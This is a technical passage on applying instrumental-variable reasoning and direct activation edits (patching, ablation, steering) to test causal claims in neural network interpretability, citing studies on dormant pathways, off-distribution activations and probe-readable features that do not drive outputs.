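An instrument is weak if it barely changes the cause. Kang and colleagues note that when an instrument is weak, even a slight violation of exclusion can produce a large error. If an edit changes the output by 0.1 through a path that bypasses the feature, the error in the Wald ratio is 0.1 when the edit changes the feature by 1, but 2 when it changes the feature by 0.05.

A weak edit also gives an unstable ratio when there is random noise, because the researcher divides by a number close to zero. Running more prompts or pairing them reduces this noise but doesn't change the error from the bypass. Mei and colleagues remove weak instruments before comparing the rest. A researcher can do the same by setting a minimum change in the feature and checking on separate prompts that each edit meets it.

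### Comparing correlations

Geneticists have another way to infer direction when they don't know which of two traits a variant affects first. Hemani, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Orienting the causal relationship between imprecisely measured traits using GWAS summary data*, compare how strongly the variant correlates with each trait. If Z affects A, A affects Y, and there is no bypass or common cause, then

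corr(Z, Y) = corr(Z, A) × corr(A, Y)

A correlation is at most 1, so the edit cannot correlate more strongly with the output than with the feature. The method therefore treats whichever variable correlates more strongly with the edit as the cause, and uses Steiger's test to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

Measurement error can reverse the inferred causal direction. Suppose the edit correlates at 0.60 with the feature the model uses and at 0.48 with the output, so the feature and output correlate at 0.8. If the researcher's probe correlates at 0.7 with the true feature and its error is random, the edit's correlation with the probe is only 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.42. This is below 0.48, so a researcher using this method would conclude that the output causes the feature.

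Hemani and colleagues give a formula for when this happens:

d = corr(A, measured A) − corr(A, Y) × corr(Y, measured Y)

The method tends to give the wrong direction when d is negative. Logits have no measurement error, so here d = 0.7 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.1. To give the right direction, the method would need a probe whose correlation with the true feature is above 0.8.

More data makes the wrong answer look more certain. With 200 reviews, Steiger's test would typically give a p-value of about 0.3 in this example, so the researcher would draw no conclusion. With 2,000 reviews, the p-value would be about 0.001.

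Hemani and colleagues applied the method to 458 pairs of gene expression levels and levels of DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA. When they assumed equal measurement error, they found that methylation was more often the cause, but this conclusion was very sensitive to differences in error between the two measurements.

In a neural network, a reversed result can only come from a problem such as a poor probe, a bypass or a common cause. But the expected result isn't evidence that the feature affects the output either. For example, the edit could have a correlation of 0.60 with an unused feature and, through a bypass, 0.48 with the output. The method would then indicate that the feature causes the output, because it assumes that one of the two causes the other.

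*Inferring causal direction between two traits in the presence of horizontal pleiotropy* (Xue and Pan, 2020) removes that assumption by also testing whether the ratio of the two correlations is zero. It combines several instruments and offers a version that allows for direct effects, under an assumption similar to Egger regression's. This version correctly found that LDL cholesterol causes coronary artery disease, while the other methods compared did not. It would still fail if the edits also affected the output through a shared path that bypasses the feature, in proportion to their effect on the feature.

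Xue and Pan also show that a common cause can reverse the correlations without any measurement error. In a toy model with edit Z, context C, feature A = Z + C and output Y = A − C, the feature has an effect of 1 on the output. The context cancels out, leaving Y = Z, so the edit has a correlation of 1 with the output but only 0.71 with the feature.

Probe error affects the other tests differently, because adjusting for an imperfect probe leaves some of the edit's association with the output unexplained even if there is no bypass. Under the formula that Hemani and colleagues derive, a probe that has a correlation of 0.7 with the feature leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent of the association unexplained. The one-edit test of Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues would then usually be inconclusive for a feature with a real effect.

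The Wald ratio is more robust because random error in the probe does not change the probe's covariance with the edit, and so does not change the ratio. But if the probe also responds directly to the edited word, its error is no longer random. Suppose the true feature is Z + C and the probe measures Z + C + 0.5Z. The edit then appears to change the feature 1.5 times as much as it does, so a true effect of 0.5 appears as 0.33.

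## Input edits compared with direct edits to activations

Economists use instruments because they usually can't set the cause to a value of their choice, but a researcher who can overwrite a network's activations can. In the toy model Y = bA + gZ + kC, raising A by 1 during a run leaves the prompt alone, so Z and C stay the same and Y changes by exactly b, whereas an input edit would give b + g. This advantage assumes that the researcher can change A and nothing else, and that later layers respond to the new value as if the network had computed it itself, but either assumption can fail.

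### Direct edits need their own exclusion condition

A direct edit to an activation can serve as an instrument. It meets the relevance condition because it changes the feature by design, and the exogeneity condition because the researcher decides when to make it. The exclusion condition requires that the edit change the output only through the intended feature.

Suppose the edit adds a vector δ to the residual stream. If u is the probe's direction, the edit changes the feature by u·δ, and any other change it makes is a side effect. If the side effect changes the output by s per unit of change in the feature, the researcher measures b + s instead of b, the feature's own effect. Making δ point exactly along u doesn't guarantee that s is zero, because the probe's direction can mix the feature with something else that later layers use.

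The three common kinds of direct edit can each violate exclusion:

| Edit | What the researcher does | How it can violate exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Replaces an activation with its value from another run | The new value also carries other differences between the runs, or doesn't fit the rest of the activations |
| Ablation | Replaces an activation with zero, its average, or its value from an unrelated prompt | The replacement is itself abnormal, so it does more than remove the feature |
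| Steering | Adds a multiple of some direction | The direction mixes several features, or the push is larger than any prompt would cause |

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) repeats an example of a bad ablation. If the joint values of two neurons always lie on a circle, replacing them with their average moves them to the center, which no input produces.

### Dormant pathways

Patching a single direction can change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* For example, suppose a model has two activations, h1 and h2. h1 is −1 in one prompt and 1 in another, but it doesn't affect any later layer. h2 is 0 in both prompts, but changing it would change the output.

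Suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from the second prompt into the first. The activations are (−1, 0) for the first prompt and (1, 0) for the second, so their projections on v differ by √2. The patch adds √2·v = (1, 1) to the first prompt's activations, which gives (0, 1). The output changes because h2 is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces. Patching h1 alone, h2 alone or both together would not change the output.

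Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the right name. If Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, the right name is "Mary". The model relies partly on which name came first. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen change in the output. They patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders, once inside the MLP at layer 8 and once in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no direct effect on the relevant later components.

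| What they patched | Fall in the preference for the right name | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |

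A fall of more than 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that the rest of the model does not use. Replacing all of the MLP's activations with those from the other prompt made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks.

The effect was even clearer for factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that changed which fact the model recalled, for 40 pairs of facts. Recall no longer changed when they removed the part of each direction that later layers don't read, and patching the whole MLP did almost nothing. In GPT-2 small, they could find a direction with a strong effect even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. Finding a direction that changes the output by searching for one is therefore weak evidence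 that the model normally uses that layer to produce the output.

In the name task, an input edit would not have distinguished the MLP direction from the residual stream direction. Swapping the order of the names changes both readouts, but the right answer is "Mary" in either order, and the model prefers it in more than 99 percent of prompts. The Wald ratio for each direction would therefore probably be close to zero, even though the residual stream direction has an effect. That effect would not show up because the swap changes both the model's signal for which position to ignore and the names in those positions, and the two changes cancel.

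The longer 2023 version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes the patch as separating directions that ordinarily move together. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes the case for calling such results illusions. The earlier paper recommends searching in the residual stream, where an earlier component cannot send information around the patch at that token, and testing a direction in ways besides measuring its effect on the output.

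More flexible searches make false positives even easier to get. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the search transform a layer's activations with an invertible non-linear function before swapping part of the result between runs. They proved that some such function can make a network appear to follow any algorithm that solves its task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs give different hidden states. In experiments with Pythia, a family of small language models, they matched a simple algorithm for the name task with 100 percent accuracy even when the models had random weights. Linear functions came close to that accuracy only in a fully trained model. A successful patch is therefore evidence about a network only when combined with an assumption about how the network encodes features. Fixing the readout in advance leaves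 much less room for this error.

### Activations outside their normal range

No prompt produces the patched state (0, 1) in the example above. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that such states are common. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from its center. The same can happen with almost any shape.

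Grant and colleagues then tested three methods on real models: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. All three produced activations that were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other.

This doesn't always matter. If later layers ignore the directions in which an activation is abnormal, the output is the same as it would have been without the abnormality. To show when it does matter, Grant and colleagues built a small network with three hidden units, each of which is silent unless its input is positive. The network assigns an input to class A if the units' total is above zero, and otherwise to class B. They added the average difference between the classes to both class B inputs:

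| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes the classification of both inputs to class A, as intended. But for the first input, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the final classification would not notice this.

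Grant and colleagues suggest moving an edited state to the nearest point between natural states of the target class. In this example, that point is the average of the two class A inputs, and the edit no longer changes the classification. They take this as confirmation that the original effect was artificial. However, an average of natural states can also be unnatural. This one has a total of 0, so the network would assign it to class B.

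An abnormal state can also seem harmless in one context but change the output in another. In an extended version of the network, a second part of the input can change the answer to a third class, C. This normally happens only when that part exceeds 1, but after the edit, 0.75 is enough. Tests that only use values below 0.75 for that part would miss the change.

To reduce the problem, Grant and colleagues trained the search to keep edited activations close to the average of natural ones with the intended values. On artificial data, this cut the distance between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and almost all edits still had the intended effect. The resulting directions also worked better on classes the search had not seen. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a milder version reduced the distance without making the edits less accurate. Grant and colleagues caution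 that smaller distances make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out. They also have no general rule for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

### Causes that single edits miss

Direct edits can also miss real causes. Mueller's standard example is two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so it still breaks if one is removed, but concluding that neither rock mattered would be odd.

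Suppose two components of a network each store a review's sentiment as 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Both are 1 for a positive review, so ablating only one leaves the output unchanged. When the review is negative, both are 0, and setting either one to 1 changes the output. Mueller therefore recommends both removing a component's activity where it is present and adding it where it is absent. If the output required both components to be 1, ablating either one in a positive review would change the output, but activating only one in a negative review would not.

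The backup heads in GPT-2 small are a related case, because they take over only once a researcher has disabled the main heads. Mueller suggests ablating the components already found and then testing the rest again. In principle, a researcher would have to test every combination of components, which is impossible in a large model.

How often this matters is uncertain. Mueller notes that nobody had yet found a group of components in a large language model that were all active at once and fully redundant. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component has at least a small effect.

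Input edits are less likely than direct edits to activations to miss redundant causes. If a model holds two copies of a feature, swapping a word in the input changes both together, though the result doesn't show which copy the model uses.

### Features that are readable but not used

Direct edits are most useful when a feature is correlated with an output but doesn't drive it. Asvin G. and Lindsey found such a case in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose activations contain an orderly representation of the model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy. They sorted activations into 20 groups by entropy, from 0 to 0.93 nats, averaged each group, and steered the model toward each average at layers 4 to 20. Across the whole range, the output's entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats in web text. If the representation fully controlled the output's entropy, the change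 would have been about 0.93 nats.

The same model also represents how surprising the latest token was. Steering along that representation changed the output's entropy by roughly as much as the difference between the groups. The surprise test covered a different range of layers (0 to 39) and used a weaker push at each one, so the effect sizes are hard to compare exactly, but a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the representations.

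An input edit supports the same conclusion about surprise. When Asvin G. and Lindsey added a more surprising token to a fixed text, entropy rose, just as it did when they steered toward higher surprise. The added token kept the activations in states that the model reaches naturally, but it could have raised entropy by many routes. Steering tested one particular representation, but it may have produced unnatural activations. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

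In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied how readability and influence develop during training. Xun tested six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training on four kinds of simple task. Probes identified the target variable almost perfectly from step 1,000 onward in every model, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the change in the answer's score with the change produced by random directions of the same length.

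In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the probe's direction did no better or worse than random directions. Four combinations from early in training showed a significant effect in the wrong direction, and one showed a significant effect in the right direction that was gone by the next measurement. Chance alone would produce about two significant results out of 48, so these five exceptions are weak evidence of a real effect.

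No model showed a significant steering effect at the end of training, although the paper's subtitle says that representations become readable "before they become causal". The results are better evidence that these directions were readable but had little influence throughout training. The lack of effect is less surprising early in training, when the larger models' own outputs contained little information about the right answer. By the end, the outputs of the three largest models distinguished right answers well, with an AUROC of about 0.9 or more, but steering still had no clear effect.

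Xun's test was limited to pushes at one place in the network, along one direction, on narrow tasks. Stronger pushes didn't help, but in the two largest models, a typical random direction changed the score by about 0.03. The largest effect of a probe's direction in any model was 0.016, so the test could not detect effects of that size in the two largest models. Repeating the test on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results, which counted only as weak support under Xun's own rules.

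Using an input edit as an instrument would probably have led to the wrong conclusion here. In the trained models, an edit that changed the right answer would change both the probe's readout and the output, so the Wald ratio would suggest an effect that Xun did not find by steering.

### A graded feature that did shift the output

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) reports a case where editing a readable feature worked. English speakers can say "I gave her a book" or "I gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favor one form. Because this preference, called verb bias, is continuous, it allows a more demanding test than switching a feature on or off.

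Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-2-13B and 22 verbs. They gave the model several sentences that used the same verb in the same form, and recorded its activations at the verb of another sentence. They averaged these activations to make steering vectors. When they added a steering vector at layer 15 or later to the activations for a new sentence, the model shifted toward the form used in the original sentences.

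They then edited the steering vectors themselves:

1. They reduced each vector to the 50 directions along which the vectors varied most.
2. They fitted a regression that predicts verb bias from these 50 numbers.
3. They made the smallest change along the regression's direction that would give a chosen value of verb bias.
4. They added the edited vector to the model's activations and measured which form it preferred.

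With unedited vectors, verbs that favor the form with "to" pushed the model further toward that form. The relationship reversed when Zhou and colleagues reversed each verb's bias, and the differences between verbs largely disappeared when they gave every verb the same extreme bias. A side effect that raised or lowered the output by a fixed amount could not produce this pattern.

This edit may have worked when others did not partly because of the choice of directions. Reducing the vectors to 50 directions excluded those along which the vectors hardly vary. Those excluded directions made the unpenalized probes of Emneby and colleagues accurate but useless for changing the output.

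Still, the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on verb bias in ordinary text, because the researchers edited vectors they had added to the model. Information in a vector can change the output when researchers edit it without producing the behavior it seems suited to explain. For example, people and language models tend to repeat an unexpected combination of verb and form more strongly than an expected one. The steering vectors contained information about how unexpected each combination was, and editing that information changed the output in the predicted way, but unedited vectors did not reproduce the stronger response to unexpected combinations.

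### Choosing between the two routes

The two kinds of edit differ in what they require and where they go wrong:

| | Input edit | Direct edit |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Choose the prompt and read the feature and output | Also change activations during a run |
| Realism of the activations | The network computes them itself, though the prompt may be unusual | They may be combinations or sizes that no prompt produces |
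| Main assumption | The edit affects the output only through the feature | The edit changes only the intended feature, and later layers respond normally |
| Possible checks | Whether the edit changes the feature, and whether edits with different side effects agree | Distance from natural activations, and comparison with random directions and whole components |
| Redundant copies | All copies change together, so the test cannot tell them apart | Editing one copy may have no effect |

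A researcher who can make both edits can use the input edit to choose values for the direct one. If swapping "flimsy" for "sturdy" raises the sentiment readout from −1 to 1 in most reviews, the researcher can set the readout to values in that range. Steering it to 15 would show how the network behaves in a state it may never reach. In the linear model, the input edit gives b + g and the direct edit gives b + s, where g and s are the edits' side effects. If the results differ, at least one edit has a side effect or the response is not linear. If they agree, the simplest explanation is that both side effects are small. The researcher can also measure g by changing the word while holding the feature fixed.

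In some situations, an input edit is the better choice or the only one:

- **The researcher can read activations but not change them.** The software that runs a model might record a probe's score for each prompt without offering any way to overwrite the activations behind it.
- **Only logged data remain.** A developer may have withdrawn a model but kept its prompts, readouts and outputs. If a coin toss chose between two wordings when the model ran, the log contains a usable instrument. Prompts that users wrote for their own purposes do not provide one.
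- **The researcher doubts that direct edits produce natural states.** An input edit shows whether the output changes when the network computes the feature itself. The prompt should be ordinary too, since models can react to text that seems out of place.

With read-only access or logged data, the researcher cannot hold the feature fixed, so exclusion remains an assumption. As in the one-edit test, the clearest result is then a negative one, where the edit changes the feature but not the output. Even this result can mislead if the edit affects the output through two routes that cancel, as in the name task.

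### Stating the assumptions

Input edits and direct edits to activations both depend on conditions that the main result cannot confirm. Lin and Liu argue that papers making causal claims should therefore list these conditions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if they failed. For activation patching, one condition is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. The original study of the name task in GPT-2 did not state this condition, and Makelov and colleagues later showed how it can fail. More broadly, Lin and Liu argue that a large effect shows that an intervention changed something but doesn't explain why.

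Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument, using a model's refusals to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. If a probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations, a researcher can say that refusal is readable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that this intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result shows that the layer contains the only mechanism behind refusal, or that the intervention would work against new attempts to get around it.

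Lin and Liu extended their audit from ten papers to 30 to find out how common such statements are. The two people who coded the papers found no sections on identification assumptions (the conditions under which the data support the causal claim) in any of the 30, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. An abstract has no room for such a section, so reading the full papers might have turned some up.

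The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57 percent of papers, and their kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Depending on how Lin and Liu settled disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a performance measure as causal evidence without stating the assumptions behind it. The smaller audit is better evidence on disclosure because it included the papers' main text. None of its ten papers had a section dedicated to assumptions, but six discussed some of them. Lin and Liu chose both samples by hand, so neither gives a rate for the whole field. They say their argument doesn't need such a rate, because a causal claim depends on its assumptions no matter how many papers omit them.

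A study of the sentiment feature could meet this standard in a few sentences. Suppose a word swap, chosen by coin toss, raises the readout by 2 and the output by 1. The researcher could report an effect of 0.5 per unit and state that this assumes the word affects the output only through the readout. They could also report how the estimate would change if that assumption were wrong. If other paths accounted for 0.4 of the 1-unit change in the output, the effect would be (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3, and if they accounted for all of it, the effect would be zero.
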